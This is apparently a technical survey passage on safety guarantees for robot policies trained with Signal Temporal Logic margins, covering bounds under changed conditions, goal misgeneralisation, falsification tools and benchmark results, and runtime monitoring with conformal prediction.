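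A deadline removes the difficulty. If the formula covers only the next 100 presses, pressing the wrong button changes the chance of satisfying it by at most 100p. When p is below 0.0005, that is less than 5 percentage points, so either button is good enough for ε = 0.05. When p is larger, about 3,200 practice presses are enough to keep the chance of failure below 10%. Yang and colleagues prove that the guarantee is possible if and only if a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether the formula is satisfied. When time advances in steps, STL formulas whose operators all have finite time limits, such as the docking formula, meet this condition, but an STL formula with an unlimited "always" does not.

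The positive result applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and the amount of training required grows with their number. It does not cover a robot with continuous positions and camera images unless someone first divides the robot's world into a manageable number of states. It also guarantees only that the learned policy is close to the best policy in the training environment, which may itself often violate the formula. With ε = 0.05, policy A would count as near-optimal even though policy B never violates the formula, and training could fail to teach the policy to avoid a hazard that affects one run in a thousand. If that hazard is common where the robot is deployed, the guarantee gives no protection.

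## Whether safety learned in training carries over to new conditions

A policy that almost never violates its formula in training may violate it much more often in a new building. The increase depends on how much the new building alters the policy's trajectories.

### A bound on the violation rate

Let p be the chance that a run in training conditions violates the formula. The training conditions and the new ones each give a probability distribution over trajectories. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. "This run violates the formula" is one such event, so

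violation rate in the new conditions ≤ p + total variation distance.

The distance can grow with every step. Two copies of the robot could run side by side, one in each set of conditions, with the same random events wherever possible. If their next states differ with probability at most 0.001 whenever the copies are in the same state, the copies diverge in at most 50 × 0.001 = 5% of 50-step runs. If p is 0.1% and every run in which they diverge ends in a violation, the new violation rate can be as high as 5.1%. For a docking run of 300 steps the bound is 30.1%, and for 1,000 steps it exceeds 100% and is useless.

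This bound is pessimistic, because a policy that tolerates small disturbances will not violate its formula every time the copies diverge. But p and the distance alone cannot give a tighter bound, since the change in conditions might turn a share of runs exactly equal to the distance from safe runs into violations.

Guarantees based on ratios, like the one for the worst 5% of runs, do not cover trajectories that had zero probability in training. The total variation bound is still useful if such trajectories are rare. If 2% of runs in the new building pass an open stairwell and the rest are distributed as before, the violation rate is at most 2.1%. If every run passes one, the bound is 100%.

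### How a margin can absorb a change

Total variation distance does not measure how far apart two trajectories are. Suppose the robot's motion has no randomness and a new floor makes it roll 1 mm further at each step. No trajectory from the old floor can then occur on the new one, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound is useless, even though a few millimetres may be harmless.

Margins repair this weakness, and this is the strongest argument that training on them should help. Pair each run on the new floor with a run on the old one that has the same starting state and the same people moving in the same way. If the old run had a margin of at least r and the new one stays less than r away from it, the new run satisfies the formula. Therefore

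violation rate in the new conditions ≤ share of old runs with a margin below r + share of pairs that come r or more apart.

For example, if 0.3% of the old runs had a margin below 0.2 m, and the new floor displaces the robot by 0.2 m or more in 1% of pairs, the violation rate on the new floor is at most 1.3%. This calculation would give no useful guarantee for a policy that satisfied the formula equally often but by only millimetres.

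This bound does not include the average margin. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, the first term would be zero for policy B, which always had 0.3 m to spare, and 5% for policy A, despite A's much higher average. The second term depends on how errors grow, and training for wide margins does not necessarily limit that growth.

### Errors in what the policy observes

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, prove a related bound on how much slightly wrong observations can raise a policy's expected cost. The bound depends on the size of the error multiplied by how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with what it observes. If this product is 0.001, the discount factor is 0.99 and the cost of a violation is at most 1 per step, the errors can add at most about 28 to the expected cost, out of a possible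 total of 100. If the product is 0.003, the bound exceeds 100.

Large increases did occur in their experiments, which used constrained reinforcement learning to train simulated robots. One robot, a car, earned reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurred a cost for crossing them or speeding. Its average cost per run rose from 0.16 with correct observations to 184 when an attacker could alter each observed quantity by up to 0.05.

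One reason for this fragility is that constrained training does not reward a policy for staying well within its limit. Liu and colleagues prove, for a sufficiently broad class of policies, that if breaking the limit would earn more reward, the best permitted policy incurs as much cost as the limit allows. Errors chosen to increase the car's reward were therefore about as harmful as errors chosen to increase its cost. Training on margins might do better because it keeps rewarding distance from the boundary after the policy meets the requirement, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

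The attacker also knew the policy and searched for the most damaging errors, whereas ordinary sensor noise is not targeted. A less effective attack, which tried to change the car's actions as much as possible in risky states, raised the cost only to 3.7.

### Widening the training conditions

A designer can also vary the training conditions so that fewer deployment conditions are new. Domain randomisation does this by randomising features such as floor grip, loads, lighting and sensor errors for each training run. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used it to train an object detector entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

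Randomisation protects a policy only in conditions that make up enough of its training. If a fraction w of the runs take place on ice and the overall violation rate is p, the violation rate on ice is at most p/w. With p at 0.1% and ice in 1% of runs, the rate on ice could be as high as 10%, because every violation might have happened on ice. If ice makes up 20% of runs, the rate on ice cannot exceed 0.5%.

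Adversarial training focuses on the most harmful conditions within a chosen range, and retraining on violations found by a search works similarly. Liu and colleagues compared random and adversarial errors on the driving task.

| Training | Reward without errors | Cost without errors | Cost under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct observations | 561 | 0.16 | 184 |
| Random errors | 557 | 0 | 184 |
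| Errors chosen to raise the cost | 506 | 0 | 0.02 |

Training with random errors gave the car almost no protection, presumably because those errors seldom resembled the attacker's. It helped somewhat in a similar task with a drone. Adversarial training nearly eliminated violations in the driving task and lowered the reward by about 10%, but in a task where the car had to drive in a circle, it lowered the reward from 447 to 270. Liu and colleagues also trained and tested with errors of the same maximum size, so the results do not show whether the protection extends to larger errors or to a different kind of change, such as worn brakes.

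### Tests of policies trained on STL margins

Experiments on margin training offer little direct evidence about new conditions, because Jones and colleagues, Meng and colleagues, Singh and Saha, and the drone study all tested their policies under the same physical conditions as in training.

Wang and colleagues trained a simulated warehouse robot to tolerate delays but did not delay it during testing. Instead, they recorded 1,000 runs of each policy and calculated how much delay each run could have absorbed. With the policy trained for delay tolerance alone, 96.3% of runs in a task that required reaching a storage area would still have succeeded if shifted by up to two steps. In a harder patrolling task, only 55% would have succeeded if shifted by one step. A real delay might have a different effect, because the robot would observe different states and choose different actions.

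Kapoor and colleagues tested a simulated car following another that sped up and braked erratically to provoke a crash. The car kept an average margin of 7.7, but its controller still used the formula after training instead of relying on a trained policy alone. At every step, the controller used a learned model of the dynamics to predict the results of possible action sequences, and chose the one with the best predicted margin.

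In *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, Meng and Fan (2023) trained a neural-network controller to maximise the margin by which it satisfies temporal-logic formulas. They report that it can adapt to various starting conditions and environmental parameters. On six tasks, it satisfied the formulas more often than several alternatives. But this comparison includes a backup policy that takes over when the controller fails, so it does not show how much of the safety came from training.

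Evidence is also limited for safe training in general. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, lists limited evidence for safety at the policy level among the field's persistent gaps. It also argues that robustness counts as evidence of safety only when researchers connect it to hazards. For example, a robot may be robust enough to complete its task in dim light but break more objects while doing so.

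### Constrained training under visual changes

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted violations under changed conditions. They used constrained reinforcement learning to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and plain-language instructions into robot movements. They did not use STL, so the study is relevant here as an example of training with an explicit safety requirement.

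Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to find objects in a house, pick them up, or do both, using a library of 150,000 varied indoor scenes. The robot incurred a cost for violations such as repeatedly colliding in a tight corner, knocking over fragile objects or touching a hot stove. They then changed the colours, lighting and materials without retraining it. The table compares its average cost per run with that of a policy trained only to complete the task.

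| Task | Task-only policy, original visuals | SafeVLA, original visuals | New colours | New lighting | New materials | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.36 | 1.85 | 3.10 | 2.49 | 2.98 | 3.21 |
| Pick up an object | 7.08 | 0.37 | 1.82 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Find and pick up | 43.36 | 8.98 | 15.34 | 8.52 | 8.24 | 12.50 |

Much of the safety carried over. Even in its worst condition on each task, SafeVLA's policy had a far lower cost than the task-only policy with the original visuals. But its cost rose by an average of 59% in the finding task, 138% in the picking task and 24% in the combined task across the four changes. For the finding task, Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit at 20% of the task-only policy's cost, or about 2.3. SafeVLA's policy met that limit with the original visuals but exceeded it under all four changes.

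The range of training scenes strongly affected safety. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same constrained training in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, the cost in the finding task was 5.01 instead of 1.85, slightly worse than the 4.76 of a policy trained with a fixed penalty. A policy seems to learn little from a constraint about hazards it rarely encounters in training.

Another test used unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible. SafeVLA's policy had an average cost of 2.20, compared with 71.68 for the task-only policy, which kept colliding with things. This is encouraging, though the difference is partly because SafeVLA's robot often stopped moving much when it could not find a solution. Stopping is a good response in a house but would be dangerous for a drone or a car on a motorway.

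Zhang and colleagues also ran a policy on a physical two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation. They had tuned the simulator to match the robot's movements and converted its camera images into object positions, which removed much of the difference between simulation and reality. They report no violation rate for the physical robot, and their simulated tests changed appearances, goals and instructions but not the dynamics. The results are therefore little evidence of how the policy would handle a slippery floor or a heavier load.

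### Training on the worst future moment

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026), a later method, trains on a quantity much closer to an STL margin. It gives each moment a safety score that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. It then trains a critic network to estimate the lowest score the robot will reach from its current state if it acts as safely as possible. Apart from discounting, this is the best achievable margin of the formula "always safe". The policy learns from the task reward in states where the critic predicts safety, and in other states it learns only to become safer. Despite the name, no shield operates after training.

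Tayal and Nambi compared this method with SafeVLA's under new colours and lighting. The table gives the average cost per run. The "changed" columns are for runs with both new colours and new lighting.

| Task | SafeVLA, original | SafeVLA, changed | ShieldVLA, original | ShieldVLA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate a cluttered room | 14.6 | 22.7 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| Find a target in a house | 1.82 | 3.27 | 1.44 | 0.77 |
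| Find and pick up | 8.98 | 12.66 | 5.50 | 7.18 |

ShieldVLA had a lower safety cost than SafeVLA throughout. But when conditions changed, both methods' costs rose by about 55% in the cluttered room, and in the combined task ShieldVLA's rose by 31% and SafeVLA's by 41%. ShieldVLA's advantage in these two tasks came mostly from being safer before the change. Its safety clearly held up better than SafeVLA's only in the house-navigation task.

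Tayal and Nambi suggest that the critic becomes more cautious when images look unfamiliar and steers the policy towards recovery, but this cannot be the direct cause because the policy runs without the critic. Training may have made the policy cautious in a way that carried over, but the experiment does not show how. With both changes, ShieldVLA's robot reached its goal without a violation in only 45% to 70% of runs.

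Sceptics stress that safety training offers no guarantee. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) acknowledges that methods such as SafeVLA's widen the range of hazards covered in training, but objects that they impose no hard constraint outside it. *VLSA* (2025) argues that training treats safety as a soft objective and leaves the robot dependent on the model's probabilistic outputs. According to *Physical AI* (2026), two standard constrained-training methods do not guarantee that individual trajectories are safe even before conditions change. These objections are correct, but safety can persist without a guarantee. SafeVLA's policy no longer met the limit in the finding task but kept most of its improvement over task-only training.

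### Learning a different goal from the one intended

A policy can also become unsafe in new conditions while still performing its task well. Suppose everyone in the docking robot's training hall wears a yellow vest. "Keep away from people" and "keep away from yellow vests" lead to the same trajectories and the same margins, so training cannot distinguish them. In a building where people wear ordinary clothes, a robot that learned the second rule may dock on time but drive close to everyone on the way. The formula is correct, and the robot may detect the people, but it has not learned to avoid them.

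In goal misgeneralisation, a policy keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a platform game in which reaching a coin earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran skilfully to the end, often ignoring the coin. Placing the coin randomly in a small percentage of training levels made the failure much less common. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave further examples in *Goal Misgeneralization* and stressed that the problem can occur even when the specification is correct, so a correct STL formula does not prevent it.

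Varied training does not always prevent a policy from learning the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied grid worlds in which few training levels distinguished the intended goal from an easier substitute. Policies trained with domain randomisation still pursued the substitute, because the rare levels had little effect on average reward. Methods that sought out levels with high regret, where the policy fell furthest short of the best possible result, were more resistant but not immune. These methods can only search levels that the designer's simulator can produce. If the simulator puts a yellow vest on every person, they cannot reveal that a robot has learned to respond to the vest rather than the person.

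## Searching for violations by minimising the robustness margin

Engineers can also use falsification, which means searching a simulator for conditions in which a trained policy violates its formula. The robustness margin can guide the search, because a run with a margin of 0.1 is usually closer to a violation than one with a margin of 0.7. Unlike margin training, which changes the policy to raise the margin, falsification keeps the policy fixed and changes the conditions to lower it.

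### A search in five runs

The engineer starts by listing the conditions that may vary, such as starting states, disturbances and surroundings, and gives each a range. For the docking robot, one condition might be when a person starts to cross the corridor, from 0 to 10 seconds into the run. Another might be how hard the robot can brake, from 0.5 m/s² on a wet floor to 2 m/s² on a dry one. The simulator runs the policy under one choice of values, and a program computes the run's margin. An optimiser uses the margins so far to choose the next values. The search ends when a margin is negative or the allotted computation runs out.

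Here is how it might go.

| Run | Person sets off (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Clearance margin | Docking margin | Margin of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The changes in run 3 go too far, so the optimiser returns to the values of run 2 and makes the floor more slippery. In run 5 the robot passes 0.4 m from the person, which violates the formula.

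With two conditions, the engineer could test every combination of 20 values of each in 400 runs. But ten conditions would need about ten trillion runs, and a disturbance that can change at every step adds many more conditions.

### Choosing the next run

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that the margin is generally non-smooth and non-convex because of its nested minimums and maximums and the complexity of the simulator. A search that only moves downhill can therefore get stuck at a low point that is still above zero, so most tools use derivative-free methods with some randomness.

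Simulated annealing makes a random change to the current conditions and keeps it if the margin falls. If the margin rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature T falls during the search. The step from run 2 to run 3 raises the margin by 0.2, so annealing would keep it 37% of the time at T = 0.2 but only 2% of the time at T = 0.05. Evolutionary methods work with a batch of runs at a time. The best known, CMA-ES, draws each batch from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the conditions with the lowest margins.

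Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the margin for untried conditions and how uncertain each prediction is. The next run tests conditions where the predicted margin is low or very uncertain. This method suits slow simulators, but Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) point out in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* that it works poorly when there are many conditions to vary.

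A learned adversary is a policy trained by reinforcement learning to choose each disturbance from the current state. According to *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025), such adversaries work well for long runs, but engineers have to train a new one for every system they test.

Gradients can help if the engineer knows more about the system. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, find the moment and the boundary that determine a run's margin. They then work backwards through linear approximations of the dynamics to calculate how changing the input at each earlier moment would bring the trajectory closer to that boundary. Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022), in *NExG*, train a neural network on example trajectories to predict the change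 in starting state that would shift a later state by a given amount. To bring the docking robot 0.4 m closer to someone at 15 seconds, the method would move the start a little in the predicted direction, simulate again, and adjust the next move. Goyal and colleagues report that it needed significantly fewer iterations than S-TaLiRo, a widely used tool based on random search and optimisation.

An annual competition compares such tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives this year's results for eight tools. Each tool searched for a violation of each requirement ten times, with at most 1,500 simulations per search. The table shows how many of the ten searches found a violation of each of four requirements when the organisers fixed the form of the input.

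| Requirement | Random inputs | Ψ-TaLiRo (Bayesian) | ForeSee (uses CMA-ES) | GLLMPro (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 s | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| If its engine stays below 3,000 rpm, a car stays below a speed of 50 for 8 s | 10 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| A levitating magnet settles near its target in time | 4 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| A pacemaker gives between 8 and 15 pulses in 10 s | 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

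Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner, and the table supports that decision. Ψ-TaLiRo was at a disadvantage because it split a single budget of 1,500 simulations among all of a system's requirements.

GLLMPro gives OpenAI's language model GPT-5 the formula and the margins so far, and asks it for inputs likely to violate the formula. GLLMPro found a violation of the 20-second speed limit in the first simulation of every search. Full throttle with no braking is an easy guess from the signal names "throttle" and "speed". The benchmarks have also been public for years and the prompts kept their original signal names, so GPT-5 may have already known how to violate some of their requirements.

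For a requirement about the gap between two cars in a line of five, a learned adversary called CRLFal found violations in eight searches out of ten, using 44 simulations on average. ForeSee also succeeded in eight out of ten but needed 523 simulations on average. Random inputs never violated the requirement.

### Margins that mislead the search

Masking hampers training, and it can also leave a search without guidance. In run 1 of the docking example, lowering the clearance margin from 1.1 to 1.0 would leave the run's overall margin at 0.7, so the optimiser would get no signal that the change helped.

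Badly scaled predicates can even steer the search away from a violation. The car's requirement about engine speed fails only if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm and the car still reaches a speed of 50. By the rules for "if" and "or", its margin is the larger of two numbers, the peak engine speed minus 3,000 and 50 minus the car's peak speed. A run that peaks at 3,500 rpm and a speed of 45 therefore has a margin of max(500, 5) = 500. Driving faster doesn't lower this margin. Easing off the throttle does, but it also slows the car, which makes a speed of 50 harder to reach. With a peak speed of 45, the car's speed affects the margin only once the engine peaks below 3,005 rpm.

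Random inputs, which ignore the margin, violated this requirement in all ten searches, while ARIsTEO, a tool that minimises the margin, succeeded in four. Scaling may not be the only reason for the difference, because ARIsTEO searches a simplified approximation of the car and checks the results on the full model. ForeSee, which succeeded every time, avoids comparing the two numbers by selecting one part of the formula at a time and trying to lower only that part's margin.

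Müller and colleagues, who tested ships at sea, instead express every predicate's margin in seconds. They divide distances by the ship's top speed and angles by its fastest turning rate, so each margin approximates how soon the predicate could change in the worst case.

Their formulas also require a ship to turn in time if it is on a collision course and must give way. A run in which the ships never meet satisfies this rule vacuously. The optimiser therefore starts by lowering a measure of how far the run is from producing an encounter. Once an encounter occurs, it lowers the robustness margin for the required turn.

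### Including cameras and detectors

A policy that relies on a camera can fail because its detector misses something, so the search has to include the detector. The simulator can render an image at each step and pass it to the real detector, and the engineer then adds conditions such as lighting, clothing and glare to the search. Replacing the detector with a model of its errors takes less computation. The search then chooses the error in each distance and when the robot misses someone. Rendered images may differ from real ones, and an error model may allow mistakes that the real detector never makes, such as missing a person in plain view for ten seconds.

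In both cases the program should compute the margin from the true positions in the simulator, not from the detector's output. Otherwise, if the detector misses a person, the run could get a large positive margin, and the optimiser would move away from the failure it was meant to find.

The margin also jumps when detection fails. Suppose the robot keeps 0.3 m to spare as the light fades, until the detector misses someone and the margin becomes −0.5. The optimiser cannot tell from the earlier margins that darker conditions are worse. For networks that classify their inputs, Yaghoubi and Fainekos propose steering the system towards inputs near the boundary where the network's output changes. In the docking example, the search could first lower the detector's confidence and then the margin.

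### Violations by learned controllers

Two of the competition's systems use neural networks as controllers. In one, the network controls the magnet in the table, and the magnet must settle near a target position after the target moves. Kötz and colleagues tested their 2026 method on this system. The method starts with one run under random inputs and trains a second neural network to predict how the system's state changes. It then replaces this second network with a short mathematical formula, which is easier to optimise, and calculates the input that minimises a smoothed version of the margin. It tries this input on the real system and, if no violation occurs, adds the new run to its data and starts again. In one case where it found a violation, it predicted a margin of −2.13 and the true margin was −2.01.

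The table compares the method with FReaK, the strongest competing tool on these requirements in the 2024 competition. FReaK's results come from the version of the problem that let each tool choose the form of its inputs.

| Requirement on the magnet | Kötz and colleagues: successful searches | Average runs needed | FReaK: successful searches | Average runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle near the target | 10 of 10 | 3.0 | 10 of 10 | 2.0 |
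| Settle near it, with more tolerance | 10 of 10 | 2.4 | 10 of 10 | 30.9 |
| Follow a set pattern in the first 3 s | 6 of 10 | 4.8 | 10 of 10 | 192.3 |

The third requirement describes a pattern that some inputs should force the magnet to break. The new method was less reliable on this requirement, though it stopped after only 10 runs. Needing fewer runs matters most for a physical robot or a simulator that takes hours per run. However, the comparison may make the method look better than it is, because Kötz and colleagues let their optimiser choose the target freely within its range, and it caused violations by moving the target rapidly. For the settling requirements, the 2026 competition rules require at least 3 time units between jumps in the target.

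The other system is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier inputs. The condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run. Yaghoubi and Fainekos searched for violations 50 times with each of four methods. Random search and simulated annealing never found one, in about 600 simulations per search. With gradient steps added, both methods succeeded in all 50 searches, after an average of 87 simulations for random search and 62 for simulated annealing. Gradient steps alone, started from three simple inputs, reduced the margin from about 0.2 to about 0.0003 but never below zero, so they found no violation.

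These violations were tiny, with an average margin of about −0.002, so they may matter little if the pressure limits were set cautiously. The results show that learned controllers can commit violations that ordinary testing misses. Neither controller was trained to maximise STL margins, so the results do not show whether such training would have removed the violations.

### What a violation proves, and what a failed search does not

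A violation found in the simulator proves that the policy can violate its formula there, and anyone can check it by replaying the run. The competition's organisers do this with the inputs that each team submits. They could not confirm some of the inputs from a tool called FalCAuN, partly because it evaluates the formula only at separate instants. Whether a real robot would fail in the same way depends on how accurate the simulator is.

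A violation may also not be the policy's fault. If the search can make a person run straight at the docking robot, it will find a collision for any policy. Müller and colleagues avoid this by requiring the other ship to obey the traffic rules that apply to it.

A search that finds no violations does not rule them out under conditions it did not try. Yaghoubi and Fainekos found violations in the steam condenser, which has been one of the competition's problems since then. In 2026, no tool that reported results on it found any. One version of the task allowed any piecewise continuous input within the permitted range, so the search space should have included violations like the ones Yaghoubi and Fainekos found.

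Even when a search finds no violation, one tool in the competition, Part-X, estimates what share of all inputs would cause one by fitting statistical models to the margins. For that version of the condenser task, the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was zero. It also gave an upper limit of zero for a requirement on the line of five cars, although its own searches had found violations in nine attempts out of ten. Such estimates depend on how well the statistical models fit, and the models can miss a small region of violations.

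Independent random runs support a firmer conclusion because they can put an upper limit on the violation rate. If each run violates the formula with probability p, the chance that n runs all satisfy it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this is below 5% whenever p is above 0.1%. So 3,000 random runs without a violation show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is at most about 0.1%. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs without a violation. An optimiser's runs do not count towards this total, because each depends on the ones before it and most may lie in a small part of the range.

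The limit also applies only to the distribution from which the engineer drew the conditions. As with domain randomisation, it is much weaker for any condition that made up few of the runs. Searching complements random testing because it can find failures too rare for random runs to reveal, while random runs measure how often a policy fails in expected conditions.

Both methods cover only conditions that someone thought to vary. A search may expose a robot that learned to avoid yellow vests instead of people if clothing is one of those conditions, but otherwise the robot will pass however long the search runs. The search also detects only violations of the formula, so it won't report a robot for driving close to an open stairwell if the formula doesn't cover stairwells.

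### Retraining on counterexamples

The obvious use of a counterexample is to train on it. The designer trains a policy, searches for conditions that cause violations, adds them to the training set, and repeats until the search finds none or time runs out. The policy then regularly encounters conditions that random training would almost never produce.

Leung and Pavone (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, train a controller in this way. Their network has a memory of the trajectory so far and takes an image of the surroundings as input, so that it can work in new but similar layouts. It learns both to satisfy an STL formula and to imitate a few human demonstrations. They note that adversarial training generally improves performance but does not necessarily give a formal guarantee. Their own controller still violated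 the formula in some cases, so they added a step that predicts violations during operation and adjusts the controller in response. In their experiments, the adjusted controller satisfied the formula.

Müller and colleagues directly tested whether retraining helps in conditions that did not come from the search. They trained a simulated ship to reach a goal while obeying the rules for giving way to another ship. In the baseline, the other ship moved at random. In three other versions, they used CMA-ES, simulated annealing or particle swarm optimisation to search for movements of the other ship that would make the current policy break the rules. The margin guided only the search. The policy received a fixed penalty for breaking a rule, and rewards for reaching the goal and sailing smoothly.

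They then tested every policy on 10,000 scenarios in which the other ship moved at random. The table gives the averages over ten training runs.

| Result on random scenarios | Baseline | Trained on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which a give-way rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Rule obeyed when it applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Scenarios without a violation | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
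| Goal reached | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |

The benefit of retraining did carry over. When a rule applied, the retrained ships broke it about half as often as the baseline did, with little difference between the optimisers used to find the counterexamples. But the retrained ships much more often got into situations where a rule applied, so the share of all scenarios with a violation fell only from 4.3% to between 3.4% and 3.7%. They also reached their goals far less often. Some of this loss may be avoidable, because Müller and colleagues tuned the training settings for the baseline and reused them for the other policies.

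On scenarios from the counterexample searches, the retrained ships obeyed the rules 72–73% of the time when the rules applied, compared with 36% for the baseline. This larger gap is weaker evidence of generalisation because the scenarios came from the retrained policies' training. Both tests used the same ranges of starting positions and the same ship dynamics. The tests show that the policies coped with unfamiliar movements by another ship, but not how they would handle a strong current or a damaged rudder.

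### Repair that preserves working behaviour

Retraining can also break behaviour that used to work. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a care robot that must reach a patient's bed soon after an alarm. The robot succeeds from almost everywhere but wastes time if it starts in the kitchen. Changing the network to fix the route from the kitchen may make the robot fail from the living room, because the same weights control both journeys.

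The method divides the possible starting states into regions and uses a verifier, a program that tries to prove that every start in a region leads to success. The method then repairs the failing regions one at a time by simulated annealing, this time changing the network's weights instead of the test conditions. A barrier in the score being optimised protects the regions that passed from changes that would break them. At the end, the verifier checks all the regions again.

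The regions that passed before the repair still passed afterwards in tests on a simulated underwater vehicle and on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. The method repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for the underwater vehicle but only 23.5% for the car. Lu and colleagues accept that some regions remain unrepaired because one controller may be unable to succeed from every starting point. The repaired controllers also had higher average margins than those repaired by other methods.

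Unlike a search, the proof covers every starting state in a verified region. But it assumes that the model of the dynamics is correct, so it would not cover the care robot on a newly polished floor. A designer also cannot judge a repair by rerunning the counterexamples that prompted it, because a policy can learn those cases and still fail in similar ones. To show that the violation rate is now below 0.1%, the designer would need another 3,000 random runs, all without a violation and none used in the repair.

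## Monitoring a formula while the policy runs

A runtime monitor evaluates the formula on the current run, even under conditions that no engineer thought to vary during falsification. If it predicts that the docking robot will pass too close to someone, it can sound an alarm, but a person or another component has to stop the robot. The system in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* also uses a similar prediction to select the throttle setting of a simulated F-16, so it is a shield as well as a monitor.

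### What the run so far can settle

The margin of a run depends on the whole trajectory, but a monitor has only the part completed so far. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015), Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues therefore calculate the range of margins the run could still end with. They give each predicate its lowest and highest possible values at every future moment, then apply the usual minimums and maximums to both ends of the range.

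In the docking run, the first three distances to the nearest person are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.9 m. After the third reading, the margin for the "always" half of the formula can be at most 0.4. It could still fall as low as −0.5 if someone walked right up to the robot and the distance dropped to zero. The table gives the ranges after each reading.

| Time (s) | Clearance half | Docking half | Whole formula |
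|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 to 1.5 | −5 to 1 | −5 to 1 |
| 7.5 | −0.5 to 0.7 | −3 to 1 | −3 to 0.7 |
| 15 | −0.5 to 0.4 | −1.5 to 1 | −1.5 to 0.4 |
| 22.5 | −0.5 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.4 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If the whole range is above zero, the run will satisfy the formula, and if it is all below zero, the run will violate it. Otherwise the outcome is undecided, and the classic monitor described in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) outputs "unknown". Deshmukh and colleagues used their ranges to stop simulations as soon as the outcome was certain, which saved 10–20% of the simulation time in most of their experiments.

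These ranges are much less useful as a safety warning, because they can't confirm a clearance failure until the robot has already come too close to someone. Physical limits can determine some outcomes earlier. A robot that is 10 m from its dock with 5 seconds left and a top speed of 1.5 m/s cannot get closer than 2.5 m, so it will miss its deadline. But people can move in many ways, so a useful warning about clearance usually requires a forecast.

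### Forecasting the rest of the run

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, train a neural network on past runs to forecast the rest of a trajectory. Their monitor joins the forecast to the part already observed, computes the margin of the combined trajectory, and subtracts an allowance for forecast error. If nothing remains, it warns of a possible violation. With a predicted margin of 0.4 m and an allowance of 0.25 m, 0.15 m remains, so the monitor gives no warning.

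Conformal prediction sets the allowance from past errors. For the docking robot, it could work as follows:

1. The engineer records 99 runs that the forecasting network did not train on.
2. For each run, the monitor predicts the margin from the first 15 seconds. The error is the predicted margin minus the true one, so it is positive if the prediction was too optimistic.
3. The engineer sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest as the allowance. Suppose it is 0.25 m.

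The true margin of a new run is then at least the predicted margin minus 0.25 m, with a probability of at least 90%. If the 100 errors, including the new run's still unknown error, are equally likely to come in any order, the new one has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case it is no larger than the allowance. In general, with K past runs and an acceptable failure probability δ, the allowance is the pth smallest error, where p is (K + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up.

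The argument holds even when the forecasts are poor, because larger forecast errors lead to a larger allowance. It also doesn't require a model of the robot or of the people. If the operator changes the clearance from 0.5 m to 1 m, the engineer can recompute the errors from the same 99 recordings without retraining the network.

Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method that sets an error allowance for each predicted state and then calculates the lowest margin possible within those allowances. This method can show which predicate is at risk and when, such as the clearance at 22.5 seconds, but its predictions are usually more cautious.

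### What 90% confidence covers

The 90% is an average over all runs, as Lindemann and colleagues note. If nine runs in ten take place in quiet corridors and the allowance is large enough in 95% of those, it could be large enough in only 45% of the remaining runs, in busy corridors, and the average would still be 90%.

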